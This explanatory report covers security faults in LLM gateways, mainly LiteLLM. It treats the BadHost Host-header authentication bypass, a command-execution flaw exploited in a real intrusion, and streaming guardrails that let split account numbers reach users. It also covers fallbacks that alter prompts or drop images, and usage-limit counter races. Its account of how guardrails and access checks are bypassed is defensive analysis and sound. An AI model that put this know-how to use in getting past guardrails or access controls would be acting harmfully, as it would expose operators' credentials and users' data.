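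Such advice ages quickly because LiteLLM is developed so fast. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows a development build of version 1.114.0 on 4 December 2026, so every release that carries one of the repairs is already well behind the newest code. Operators who upgrade get new endpoints, settings and defaults along with the repairs. The most informative test in LiteLLM's documentation is the one that revealed the gap in the *instructions* field, because it recorded whether the flagged text had reached the provider, not just the guardrail's verdict.

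## BadHost: when the access check and the router read different paths

While the guardrail faults in LiteLLM let content past a check, a vulnerability made public in May 2026 affected an earlier step, where the gateway decides whether a caller may use an address. It arose from the interaction between LiteLLM and Starlette, a small Python framework that receives web requests and passes each one to the code that handles it. LiteLLM's gateway uses FastAPI, a larger framework built on Starlette. Much other software for running language models also uses Starlette.

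The flaw's discoverers named it BadHost. CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the flaw in Starlette as CVE-2026-48710 and its consequence in LiteLLM as CVE-2026-49468.

### One request, two paths

The first line of an ordinary web request contains the path, the part of the address that identifies a page or function. The host name comes separately, in the Host header, so that one server can serve several sites. The caller writes both, and the web server passes them to the application unchanged.

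Starlette then derived the path in two ways. Its router, which chooses the code to run, used the path that the server had received. Starlette also gave developers *request.url*, an object that holds the full address. It built this object by joining the Host value to the path and parsing the combined string. OSV's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw to Starlette's failure to check that the Host value was well formed before using it.

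Internet standards do not allow a Host value to contain certain punctuation marks that separate the parts of a URL. If a caller included one anyway, the parser split the host from the path in the wrong place. The path in *request.url* then differed from the path the caller had requested, which the router still used.

Let *h* be the Host value, *p* the path that the server received and *u*(*h*, *p*) the path that Starlette gets by joining and parsing the two. The router runs the code for *p*. An access check that reads *request.url* gives its verdict on *u*(*h*, *p*). The check is sound only if

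*u*(*h*, *p*) = *p*.

This holds for every *h* that follows the standards, so ordinary traffic and ordinary tests never reveal a problem. But the caller chooses *h*.

LiteLLM's access check depended on the two paths matching. Its function *get_request_route* used the path from *request.url* to identify the requested route. Some routes are public, while management routes require credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection*, a crafted Host value could make the check treat a protected management route as public. FastAPI would then run that route for a caller who had supplied no key.

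LiteLLM advises affected operators to look for unexpected changes to keys, users and settings, which suggests that an intruder could make such changes. At the company that masks Ana's address, an intruder might be able to get around the guardrail by changing the gateway's settings, without having to trick it.

The access check failed only on visibility, one of the three conditions for a sound check. It ran, and the gateway acted on its result, but it read the wrong path. This is harder to catch than the empty payloads that LiteLLM sent to Lakera. A developer can write a rule that refuses requests with nothing to inspect, but that rule would not help here because the check received a complete and plausible path.

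The people who found BadHost attributed it to how components were combined. In remarks quoted in InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways*, they describe three layers: web servers pass on the raw Host header, Starlette builds a URL from it, and application developers assume that the URL's path is safe for access decisions. "Each component behaves correctly in isolation," they write. That is a little generous to Starlette, since the standards define a valid Host value and the eventual fix was to enforce them. Still, a malformed URL object does no harm until other code bases a decision on it, and the developers of that code relied on an assumption about Starlette.

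### The vLLM audit and the two repairs

A senior expert at the security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw by manual analysis on 27 January 2026, while the firm was auditing vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on one's own machines. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security audits of open-source software, managed the audit, and the Alpha-Omega Project sponsored it (OSTIF, *BADHOST*, 2026).

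An audit of an application was a good place to find BadHost. Someone reviewing only Starlette might have noticed that a malformed header produces an odd URL and thought little of it, while someone reviewing only an application's access check would have seen a sensible comparison against the request's path. InfoQ notes that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during Project Glasswing, missed BadHost. But InfoQ does not report whether anyone had asked the model to examine Starlette together with the software that uses it, so the miss is weak evidence about what such models can find.

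SecWest's *BadHost*, a page by security researchers who publicised the flaw, gives the disclosure dates. X41 notified Starlette's maintainer on 4 February and supplied a demonstration. The maintainer replied the next day and proposed a patch on 1 March, but Starlette 1.0.1, which contains the fix, came out only on 21 May. Public disclosure followed on 22 May, along with a free online scanner, so operators had about a day to update before the details were public. SecWest complains that the patch went unreleased for nearly three months and then came out without a warning to the many projects that needed it.

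OSTIF is more sympathetic to the maintainer, who was also handling many other security reports. It calls BadHost a "responsibility gap". If the maintainer had declined to act, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves individually, and in OSTIF's view the maintainer had no obligation to them. OSTIF published its fuller account because operators were slow to update and researchers kept finding vulnerable services.

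Starlette 1.0.1 checks the Host value against the standards' grammar when it builds *request.url*. If the value is malformed, Starlette uses the server's own address instead, so the path in *request.url* should match the received path whatever the caller sends. The change protects every application that installs it, even if the developers have never heard of BadHost. Many AI tools ship with their own copy of Starlette inside a container, and SecWest warns that checking the packages on the host machine is not enough.

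LiteLLM fixed its side of the problem in version 1.84.0, after Le The Thang of KCSC and Kim Ngoc Chung of One Mount Group reported the bypass. The access check now takes the path from the *scope*, the record of the request that the web server passes to the application. The router uses the same value, so the Host header no longer affects which route the check evaluates.

LiteLLM's developers then searched the gateway's code for every other place that worked out a route from the URL and changed those too. These follow-up changes are in versions 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2 and in a patched release of 1.83.10. Version 1.85.0 lacks them, although it is newer than 1.84.3. LiteLLM recommends the later releases for complete mitigation.

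LiteLLM's repair is likely to last longer than Starlette's because it leaves only one reading of the path. Starlette's repair makes two readings agree, but a future change to the parser could make them disagree again. SecWest and OSTIF both call LiteLLM's repair the durable fix. They also expect bugs of this kind to recur, which is a reason to search for such disagreements systematically, as protocol fuzzing does. An operator is best off with both repairs, since other code in the same application may still read *request.url*.

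### Moderate for the framework, critical for the gateway

Vulnerability databases commonly use CVSS, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 by how easy they are to attack and how much damage an attack does. Starlette's advisory gave the flaw 6.5, or "moderate". This score assumes that an attack is easy to carry out over the network without credentials, has a limited effect on the confidentiality and integrity of data, and has no effect on availability.

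The scores for LiteLLM are higher, though the scorers disagree. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-49468, includes scores from GitHub and from Red Hat, which distributes affected software. GitLab's *LiteLLM* (2026) gives a third score.

| Flaw | Scorer | Score | Assumed difficulty | Assumed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | Starlette's advisory | 6.5 | Low | Limited |
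| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-49468 | Red Hat | 8.1 | High | Severe, within the gateway |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-49468 | GitHub | 9.5 | Low, if certain conditions hold | Severe, extending to connected systems |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-49468 | GitLab | 10 | Low | Severe, extending beyond the gateway |

GitHub used a newer version of CVSS than the others, so small differences between the scores mean little. The larger disagreement is over how to score conditions outside LiteLLM's code. An attack is easy if the gateway faces the internet directly, but may be impossible if a suitable proxy sits in front of it. Red Hat appears to have treated this dependence as part of the attack's difficulty and GitHub as a precondition, while GitLab appears to have left it out.

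The finders consider the flaw critical and objected to the 6.5 severity score. SecWest argues that the flaw is "a primitive, not an outcome", meaning that the harm it causes depends on what other programs do with the URL. X41 found several popular open-source projects that based security decisions on *request.url*. In some of them, it demonstrated how an attacker could use the malformed header to bypass authentication, send requests to internal systems, or run code on the server.

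Both assessments are defensible. Someone who scores a library cannot know what every dependent program does with it, and Starlette by itself only produced a wrong string. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly rated the technical impact of the Starlette flaw "partial" and that of the LiteLLM flaw "total". But many operators use the score to decide what to update first, and their risk comes from the whole stack. InfoQ quoted a commenter from OSTIF who blamed the medium rating for poor patch rates. A company that runs an internal tool with no CVE number of its own would see only the 6.5 score.

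A program is open to this bypass only if it makes a security decision from the rebuilt URL, as SecWest itself explains. The finders' side therefore overstates how widespread the risk is. SecWest's headline refers to most of the Python AI stack, and InfoQ reports 325 million downloads of Starlette a week. The number of programs that contain Starlette is an upper limit on the number at risk and may be far above it.

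### How a proxy in front repaired the check

LiteLLM's original advisory, reproduced in OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), states in bold that "Most deployments are not affected." Companies often place another server, such as a content delivery network, a load balancer or a reverse proxy, in front of an application to receive requests first. Many of these servers use the Host header to decide where to send a request, and they do not forward it if the header's value is malformed or matches no configured site.

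Such a proxy lets through only values of *h* for which *u*(*h*, *p*) = *p*. LiteLLM's check then works correctly, with no change to its code or Starlette's. So combining components can restore a safety property as well as destroy one. The proxy's developers did not need to know about LiteLLM, because they had their own reasons to reject bad host names.

Because this kind of repair is part of the deployment, someone can undo it without changing the gateway. Suppose Ana's company keeps its gateway behind a load balancer, and a developer later opens the gateway's port to the office network so that a nightly job can connect directly. Requests from that network then bypass the load balancer, which leaves an old version of LiteLLM exposed to anyone who can reach the port. The nightly job works, and the logs may look normal.

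The advisory gives no count to support the word "most". SecWest points out that teams often run AI services directly on an application server in laboratories, on workstations and on internal networks, which frequently lack the protection common on production websites. That describes many experimental gateways, but SecWest gives no count either.

LiteLLM's documentation is more cautious than the advisory, saying that operators may be affected if they run the gateway server, use a version before 1.84.0 and let untrusted clients reach it. A proxy in front of the gateway reduces the risk and, depending on its configuration, may remove it. SecWest and OSTIF report that nginx, Apache and Cloudflare reject their demonstration by default, while LiteLLM warns that an nginx proxy set to forward the client's Host value unchanged may not give full protection. Both can be true, because a proxy that stops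 one malformed value may still pass another. SecWest also recommends a separate test for front ends that accept HTTP/3. LiteLLM treats filtering at the edge as a stopgap until the operator can upgrade.

### Confirmed attacks and the command execution flaw

Attackers have exploited LiteLLM, but the best-documented attacks involve another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which is easy to confuse with BadHost. According to MITRE's record, LiteLLM let users test a tool server before saving it. These servers use MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The user could supply the command that starts the server, and the gateway ran it on its own machine. LiteLLM required a valid key but did not check the holder's role, so an employee with an ordinary key could run any command with the gateway's privileges.

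This was a defect in LiteLLM alone. The command would run even if the access check and the router read the same path. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 8 June 2026, which confirmed that attackers were using it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

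The command execution flaw lets anyone with a key run commands on the machine. BadHost's path mismatch could let an outsider reach the same function without a key. Together, the two flaws could extend the danger from insiders and people with stolen keys to anyone who can connect to the gateway.

The fixes arrived in different releases, so an operator could install one and still be vulnerable. Installing LiteLLM 1.83.7 in response to CISA's June warning removed the command execution flaw and so broke this chain. But that version still took the path from *request.url*, so the management routes remained open to the bypass unless the operator had also updated Starlette or had a suitable proxy in front of LiteLLM.

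Microsoft (2026) described a real intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway on 26 August. The attacker's code searched the gateway's environment for credentials, including providers' API keys, LiteLLM's master key and its database connection details. It later used the database details to copy records of models and virtual keys. The attacker also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and installed a backdoor. Gateways are attractive targets because they keep the credentials for many other services in one place.

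Microsoft's investigators have high confidence that the exposed gateway was the likely entry point. They say the intrusion is consistent with an attacker chaining CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw, but they do not establish that the attacker used both. An attacker who already had a valid key would have needed only CVE-2026-42271.

CISA added the Starlette flaw itself to its catalogue on 2 September and set a 16 September deadline for action. The entry, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, notes that attackers could chain the flaw with CVE-2026-42271, but does not name the product in which the flaw was exploited. CISA added seven flaws around that time, including this one, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM among the other affected products.

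There is less evidence of exploitation for CVE-2026-49468, LiteLLM's own number for the bypass. CISA's assessment of 23 June recorded no exploitation, but it predates both Microsoft's report and the September additions. An attack that uses a malformed Host header to get past LiteLLM's access check exploits the fault that CVE-2026-49468 describes, but investigators could reasonably file it under Starlette's number, as Microsoft did when it described the chain.

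Upgrading closes these routes but does not remove an intruder who has already used them. If untrusted clients could reach an affected gateway, LiteLLM tells the operator to replace any API keys created during the exposure and to review the management logs. Microsoft recommends replacing all credentials associated with an exposed or compromised gateway. It also advises companies to keep providers' keys in a managed secret store, since the attacker in the case it described found them in the gateway's environment.

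## Streaming: checking a reply while it is being delivered

LiteLLM's access check had a complete request to examine before the gateway acted on it, but an output guardrail often has to assess an unfinished reply. Chatbots usually stream their replies, which means the provider sends the text in small pieces as the model generates it and the application displays each piece on arrival. Users can start reading almost at once, so they may already have read part of a reply by the time the guardrail blocks it.

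### An account number in two pieces

Suppose Ana's company adds a rule that the chatbot must never show a customer's account number. The numbers look like 0000-1234-5678, and the guardrail finds every such number in any text it receives. The model writes one, and the provider happens to send it in two pieces, "0000-12" and then "34-5678". If the guardrail checks each piece separately, it correctly finds no account number in either, but the user's screen joins them and shows the full number.

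Software often splits a stream without regard to meaning. Agents built on Amazon Bedrock apply their guardrail every 50 characters by default. An example in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the interval to three, which splits "Hello" into "Hel" and "lo".

The guardrail can instead check all the text received so far each time a piece arrives, but its verdict can affect only that piece and later ones. When "34-5678" arrives, the guardrail recognises the number and the gateway can withhold that piece, but the user already has "0000-12". NeuralTrust, whose TrustGuard product connects to LiteLLM, recommends holding replies back, partly to avoid releasing such partial identifiers.

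A check on a partial reply can also be too strict. If the company's parcel numbers have four groups of digits, the first three groups look exactly like an account number until the fourth arrives.

Guardrails that rely on a trained model have a similar problem. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a detector based on the model Qwen2.5-7B on complete replies and then used it to judge replies in progress. Its macro F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed harm and false alarms, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The entire loss came from false alarms. The detector passed 93% of harmless replies when it judged them whole but only 63% when it judged them token by token, while its detection of harmful replies rose from 92% to 98%. One likely reason is that a detector running at every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

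### How long the gateway holds the text

The safest design holds back the whole reply until it has been checked. In NeuralTrust's connector, an administrator turns this on with the *incremental_diff* setting, though despite the name, the user waits for the full answer. The connector collects the complete reply, inspects it once, applies any masking and then sends the result on in streaming format. The mode protects streamed replies only in the Chat Completions format. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI's guardrails library also validate the whole reply by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels this choice "safe" and streaming "fast".

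DefenseClaw, a proxy documented by Cisco AI Defense, holds back only the beginning of a reply. In action mode, which lets it block text, it collects the first 1,024 bytes by default and scans them before releasing them. It scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. If a scan finds a violation, the proxy sends a notice in the provider's format and ends the stream. Once the reply is complete, the proxy runs its regular inspection on the full text.

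The scans during the stream only match patterns, because asking a language model to judge each piece would take too long. A violation that only a model can recognise is therefore not found until the final inspection, when most of a long reply has already been sent. Text that matches a pattern can also reach the user before a scan finds it, since Cisco's documentation describes no further holding of ordinary text after the initial release. If an account number occupies characters 1,600 to 1,613, the scan at about 1,524 characters runs too early to find it. The next scan, at about 2,024, can find the number, but the user has probably received it by then.

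Other services keep buffering throughout the reply. In Bedrock's default mode, which AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous, the guardrail buffers one or more pieces, scans them and releases them before moving on to the next. Azure's default content filter works the same way, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The user therefore sees only text that has passed a scan. Neither page explains whether a scan includes the end of the previous buffer, which it would need to catch an account number split across two buffers. Some gateways let the operator set the buffer size. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* notes that a smaller buffer allows quicker rejection but may require more calls to the guardrail.

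Both cloud services also offer an asynchronous mode, which delivers text immediately and scans it in the background. Bedrock blocks the remaining pieces once it finds inappropriate content, but it cannot mask sensitive information in this mode. Azure guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. NeuralTrust's default mode, *block_only*, inspects the growing text during generation but does not guarantee inspection before delivery, and it discards any masking.

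According to another page of NeuralTrust's documentation, apparently for an earlier version of the connector, LiteLLM also checks a streamed reply only after delivering it, as Portkey does. NeuralTrust calls this "detection after the fact, not prevention". LiteLLM's model-level guardrails, by contrast, checked streamed replies but skipped ordinary ones, so operators need to test both kinds separately.

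The promise that an operator can make to users depends on the design, even if the guardrail recognises every violation in a complete text.

| Design | Documented examples | What the operator can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | NeuralTrust, *incremental_diff* | No bad text delivered |
| Hold every buffer until a scan passes | AWS, synchronous; Microsoft, default | No bad text delivered, if each violation is visible in a single scan |
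| Hold the first buffer, then scan at intervals | Cisco AI Defense, action mode | Bad text at the start withheld if a pattern matches it; later bad text cut short |
| Deliver at once and scan alongside | AWS, asynchronous; Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter; NeuralTrust, *block_only* | Bad text cut short |
| Deliver everything, then scan | Portkey; Cisco AI Defense, observe mode | Bad text recorded |

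The weaker promises are more useful for some rules than for others. Dangerous instructions may run to several pages, so stopping them after two sentences prevents most of the harm. But an account number is fourteen characters long, so a filter that reacts within 1,000 characters will often react after the user has the whole number. For the company's rule, cutting the text short may be little better than recording it.

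### Tool calls that arrive in pieces

A stream can also carry tool calls, with the arguments spread over many pieces. DefenseClaw treats these more strictly than text. In action mode, it holds every piece of a tool call until the stream has ended and the call has passed inspection. This usually adds little delay, because an application normally needs the complete arguments before it can run the tool. Holding a tool call is also more useful than holding text, because a program may act on the call immediately, and stopping the stream afterwards can't undo an action such as sending an email.

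NeuralTrust warns that pieces of streamed tool calls can bypass inspection in released versions of LiteLLM. Its *incremental_diff* mode avoids this by assembling the whole reply first. A policy can then rewrite the arguments. Fiddler never masks tool-call arguments and always blocks the call instead. If a guardrail replaced Ana's address with a placeholder, an email tool would try to deliver the message to the placeholder.

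### Matching a pattern across the cuts

A gateway that scans a reply as new text arrives should also rescan the end of the old text. For the company's account numbers, an overlap of thirteen characters is enough, because any number that ends in the new text then falls entirely within the scan. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to divide a stream, into fixed batches of characters or with a sliding window.

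Some patterns have no maximum length. For example, a rule might forbid two words on the same line with anything between them. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that no fixed overlap can catch every case, because the gap between the words can always be longer than the overlap. The gateway could rescan the whole reply each time a new piece arrives, but the work then grows roughly with the square of the reply's length.

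Frost's matcher instead tracks how much of each pattern has been matched so far, updating with every character. Each policy rule consists of two patterns, and a reply breaks the rule once both have appeared anywhere in it. The matcher checks each piece before the gateway releases it, so the gateway can withhold the piece that would complete a violation.

A pattern for the whole word "color" matches if the text received so far ends in "color", but the match disappears if the next piece starts with "s". Frost's matcher treats such a match as provisional and drops it if the next character disproves it. But if a provisional match completes a violation, the matcher blocks immediately, without waiting for the next character. The same sentence can therefore pass or fail depending on where the provider cuts it, although Frost describes the policy as "chunk-invariant". Frost proves only that the matcher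 always agrees with a full rescan at the same cuts.

Frost tested this on 101,653 cases, most of them generated texts cut at random places. Implementations in Python and TypeScript agreed with the full rescan at every cut. Speed depended on the size of the pieces. For a harmless reply of 16,384 characters, the matcher and Python's built-in pattern search took these total times:

| Characters per piece | Matcher that keeps its progress | Full rescan at every piece |
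|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

Rescanning is simpler, and it is also faster when pieces are large, so the matcher mainly helps gateways that forward very small pieces.

The method withholds only the piece that completes the pattern, so "0000-12" still reaches the user. To withhold every digit, a gateway would have to hold back the most recent thirteen characters throughout the reply. This delays the user much less than holding back the whole reply, but it works only for patterns with a known maximum length and does not help with harm that a guardrail has to detect from meaning.

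### Measured delay and exposure

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delay added by different designs for guardrails that judge meaning, by replaying replies at different speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 short segments, and each call to the guardrail took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model to check each segment added 576 milliseconds. The paper's own design, also called SentGuard, checks one segment while the model writes the next, and shows the user only segments that have passed. At speeds up to 160 tokens per second, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a segment, so each check finishes before the next segment is ready, and only the last check adds delay, of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fall slightly behind and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

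Holding the whole reply and checking it once also delays its end by only 36 milliseconds, but users care about when it begins. At 20 tokens per second, someone waiting for the whole reply sees nothing for about eight seconds, whereas SentGuard could show its first segment after roughly half a second. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a similar gap, with a mean time to the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 without. NVIDIA ran the streaming test with *stream_first* switched on, so some of the gain probably came from delivering text before checking it.

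SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Even if each sentence is held until it passes, the user can still see harmful text, because the guardrail may pass a harmful sentence and detect the danger only when it checks the next one.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, came closer to measuring exposure, using 813 unsafe replies in which the benchmark marks the sentence where the harm begins. Their guardrail, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a text are, so it can react before the text itself breaks a rule. The 8-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% of the replies by the end of the marked sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Even in the first group, a user who receives each token immediately might see most of the marked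 sentence. StreamGuard stops a reply only after two unsafe predictions in a row. It raised false alarms on 4.5% of a set of harmless replies that share vocabulary with dangerous requests.

The guardrails that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the models in the comparison needed to produce a token. At that speed, most of the exposure comes from waiting for the evidence to appear in the text, so faster hardware would do little to reduce it.

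Li and colleagues also built a monitor for unfinished replies, which removed the false-alarm problem. At the same model size, it reached a macro F1 of 97.45 and stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. An operator can choose how many suspicious tokens the monitor must count before it stops a reply. Raising this number from one to ten increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. A higher number also lets more of a harmful reply reach the user, unless the gateway is holding the reply.

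None of these experiments tested account numbers. The benchmarks mostly contain harmful advice and abuse, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the same models would protect short identifiers.

### When the application has to act on the verdict

If text is sent before the check finishes and then fails it, the application has to remove the text because the gateway no longer can. Microsoft recommends Azure's asynchronous mode only to customers who can hide text already on the screen or have other controls. Azure tells the application how far into the text the filter has checked. The application also has to detect when no check took place. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request unfiltered and reports the error in a field of the response.

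Portkey leaves even more to the application. By default, it doesn't send the guardrail's results. When it does, it sends them in an extra piece after the marker that ends the stream. Anthropic's software library can't read these results in streams that use Anthropic's format. Portkey suggests that the application use the results to hide the reply, ask again or switch to another model. An application that stops reading at the end marker never receives them, so the account number stays on the screen even though Portkey checked the reply as documented and the application handled the stream in the usual way.

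## Retries, fallbacks and routing: when a second attempt differs from the first

An application can deliberately make a second attempt after a bad reply by asking again or switching models. Gateways also make second attempts automatically when a provider returns an error or takes too long, and the user usually sees only the attempt that worked.

A second attempt may go to a different place in a different format, but whatever made the first one acceptable must also be true of the second. Suppose Ana's company runs a model on its own machines and uses a hosted model as the fallback, with its masking guardrail attached only to the hosted model. If the company's own model crashes, the gateway sends the request to the hosted provider, including Ana's address unless the gateway first runs the hosted model's guardrail. An earlier approval of the text doesn't cover this, because it applied to sending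 the text to the company's own machines.

A second attempt should also keep the application's instructions, the request content and the usage limits. LiteLLM users have reported faults in all three. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) collects these reports from LiteLLM's bug tracker. It marks only three of its sixteen claims as tested, and it was last updated in March, so its account of unfixed faults is several months old.

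### A reply that a second model finishes

If a provider fails halfway through a streamed reply, the user already has some of the text. According to tianpan.co's *The Provider Failover That Swapped Your Safety Policy Mid-Conversation* (2026), the gateway can discard that text and start again, which confuses the user, or ask another provider to continue. In the second case, the gateway gives the new model the partial reply as though that model had written it, and some models reject requests in this form.

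LiteLLM's issue 18229 concerns streamed calls that fail and are taken over by another provider. When this happened, the gateway put a generic system prompt, beginning "You are a helpful assistant", in front of the continuation. Theory Delta describes this as overwriting the application's persona, but adding a prompt does not necessarily delete the original. The second model may receive both sets of instructions, and its output then depends on how it handles conflicts between them. If a company's system message forbids showing account numbers, the part of a reply written by the second model may follow that rule less reliably than the part written by the first. Operators had no setting to turn the extra prompt off, and in March 2026 the developers had no plan to fix the problem.

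Developers can have good reasons to give a fallback model different instructions. In *v1.55.8-stable*, Dholakia and Jaffer introduced an option for callers to supply a separate prompt for the fallback model, because prompts that suit OpenAI's models may not suit Claude. A developer who uses this option writes both prompts and can put the rule about account numbers in each. In issue 18229, by contrast, the gateway supplied the wording without the developer's knowledge.

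Joining two replies can also cause the output guardrail to miss an account number that is split between the two providers' streams. If the guardrail restarts its scan with the second stream, it detects no account number in either part, even if the gateway buffers each stream correctly.

Wang and Tian's gateway design prevents a single reply from combining output from two models. It allows a fallback only until the first piece of the reply has gone to the user. A later failure ends the request, which may leave the user with an incomplete answer.

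### An image that the first attempt removed

In issue 15803, an application sent a request containing an image, and LiteLLM's code for OpenAI altered the shared list of messages while preparing the first call. That call failed, and when the gateway fell back to Google's Gemini, the image was missing because of that change. OpenAI accepts an image as a link in a field called *image_url*, while Gemini needs the image data itself.

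In Python, the language of most of LiteLLM's code, a function that receives a list gets the original list, not a copy. Any change the function makes is therefore visible to every other function that uses the list. Let *x* be the request, *a* the conversion for the first provider and *b* the conversion for the second. The second provider should receive

*b*(*x*),

but if *a* alters the shared request, it receives

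*b*(*a*(*x*)).

Both converters can pass their own tests, since each test starts with a fresh request. The fault appears only when *b* runs after *a* on the same object. An employee who uploads a photograph of an invoice would still get an answer, but it would be based only on the text. The person who reported the issue confirmed the loss from the usage record, which showed zero image tokens. According to Theory Delta, the developers closed the issue as "not planned".

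The usual remedy is to keep a clean copy of the request and make each attempt from that. The gateway needs to discard the converter's changes but keep the guardrail's. If it copies the request before the masking guardrail runs, the fallback restores Ana's address along with the image. The gateway therefore has to make the copy after the guardrail and before the first converter, unless it runs the guardrail again on every attempt.

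Routing can also make a request fail visibly. OpenAI's Responses API can return encrypted items that an application sends back with its next request. In an incident that LiteLLM documented, the router sent some of these follow-up requests to a deployment whose API key belonged to a different organisation. The provider could not verify the encrypted items and refused the requests. Users lost service, but no model answered from an incomplete conversation. The missing image caused no refusal because a message without an image is valid.

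LiteLLM's developers were still narrowing what passes between attempts in late 2026. Releasebot's entry for the 4 December development build lists a change that forwards only a function's own arguments to fallbacks. The entry does not mention images, so an operator who relies on fallbacks for them should make the first provider fail and check what the second one receives.

### Five requests that all read zero

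A gateway enforces a usage limit by reading a counter and refusing the request if the count has reached the limit. In the example from issue 18730, the limit was 100 tokens per minute and five requests arrived together. The gateway read a count of zero for all five before updating it for any of them, so it let them all through, and they used 663 tokens.

Theory Delta attributes such overshoots to counters that the gateway reads, changes and writes back without synchronisation. If two replies of 130 tokens finish together, both updates may start from zero and write 130, so the counter misses half the usage. Programmers prevent this with an atomic update, which no other update can interrupt. But atomic addition alone would not have prevented the overshoot from the five requests, because they had all passed the check before there was any usage to add. The gateway gets a reply's token count only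 when the reply is finished.

A test that sends one request at a time never creates this overlap. The five requests averaged about 133 tokens. If they were sent in turn, the first would pass with the count at zero and raise it to about 133, and the gateway would refuse the second. The limit would appear to work, with a small overshoot. If the limit is *L* and each request uses *t* tokens, requests sent in turn use less than *L* + *t* in total. If *n* requests all pass the check before any is counted, they use *nt*, however low the limit is.

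Sending a thousand requests one at a time would not reveal the fault either. A tester can trigger it with a simulated provider that withholds every reply until all five requests have arrived. In real use, requests overlap easily because model calls are slow. In Wang and Tian's live tests, the median request took about 3.3 seconds, and any other request that arrived during that time could have read an outdated count.

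Request limits are easier to repair than token limits, since the gateway can add one to the count as it checks. LiteLLM's developers made one such check atomic in early 2026, in pull request 22002. For token limits, the gateway has to set aside an estimate before the call and correct it afterwards. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* describes a newer feature that does this, with separate limits for input and output tokens.

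Suppose a deployment is limited to 100,000 output tokens per minute. If a request caps its reply at 1,024 tokens, the gateway reserves 1,024. If neither the request nor the deployment sets a cap, the gateway by default reserves the model's maximum reply length or a quarter of the limit, whichever is smaller. For a model that can write 32,768 tokens, it reserves 25,000. Four such requests fit at once, and the gateway refuses a fifth until one of them finishes and releases its unused tokens. These reservations prevent the reported race as long as the gateway checks the available capacity and reserves the tokens in a single step.

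Usage can still exceed the limit a little, since four replies at the model's maximum length would total 131,072 tokens. An operator can prevent this by raising the most a request can reserve from a quarter of the limit to all of it. Each uncapped request to this model then reserves the full 32,768 tokens, so only three fit at once, and their total stays under the limit. If a model's maximum is above the limit, the same setting allows only about one uncapped request per minute. LiteLLM advises callers to set a cap close to the length they expect.

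The gateway refunds a reservation once for each failed attempt, so a request that succeeds on its third try doesn't use up three allowances. Companies that run several copies of the gateway have to connect them to a shared store, or each copy may allow the full limit. This doesn't establish that the developers fixed issue 18730, which concerned the older combined limit that is still available. Operators who use that limit should repeat the test with five simultaneous requests.

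Theory Delta groups the budget race with a more expensive failure, in which a user set a $50 budget and spent $764.78. The overspending came through a particular client library, and LiteLLM reportedly did not enforce the budget at all. That sounds more like a check that never ran than a counter that lost some updates, so atomic counters might not fix it. As of March 2026, the developers had not merged pull request 20979, the proposed fix for the race.

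Issue 20977 reports a similar race in the counter that tracks a provider's failures. When the count reaches a threshold, LiteLLM normally stops using the provider for a while, which it calls a cooldown. If ten calls fail together and each update starts from zero, the counter may end at one instead of ten and never reach the threshold. The router then keeps sending requests to a provider that is down. Each failure can trigger another fallback, which gives the faults in prompts and images more chances to occur. Atomic addition would be enough here, because the gateway detects each failure as soon as it happens and every failure counts as one.

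### What 428 routers did with requests

An application usually can't tell whether a reply came from a first attempt or a third. The gateway can keep a record, and the December build of LiteLLM includes a change to record which deployment each attempt ran on. But a caller who relies on this record has to trust both the operator and the operator's software.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often that trust is misplaced in one part of the market. They studied routers, their term for gateways that resell or share model access. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study, describes the test. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside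 a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code could do no damage. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and ran every tool call it received, while the sandbox monitored for suspicious network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent then reviewed the flagged cases.

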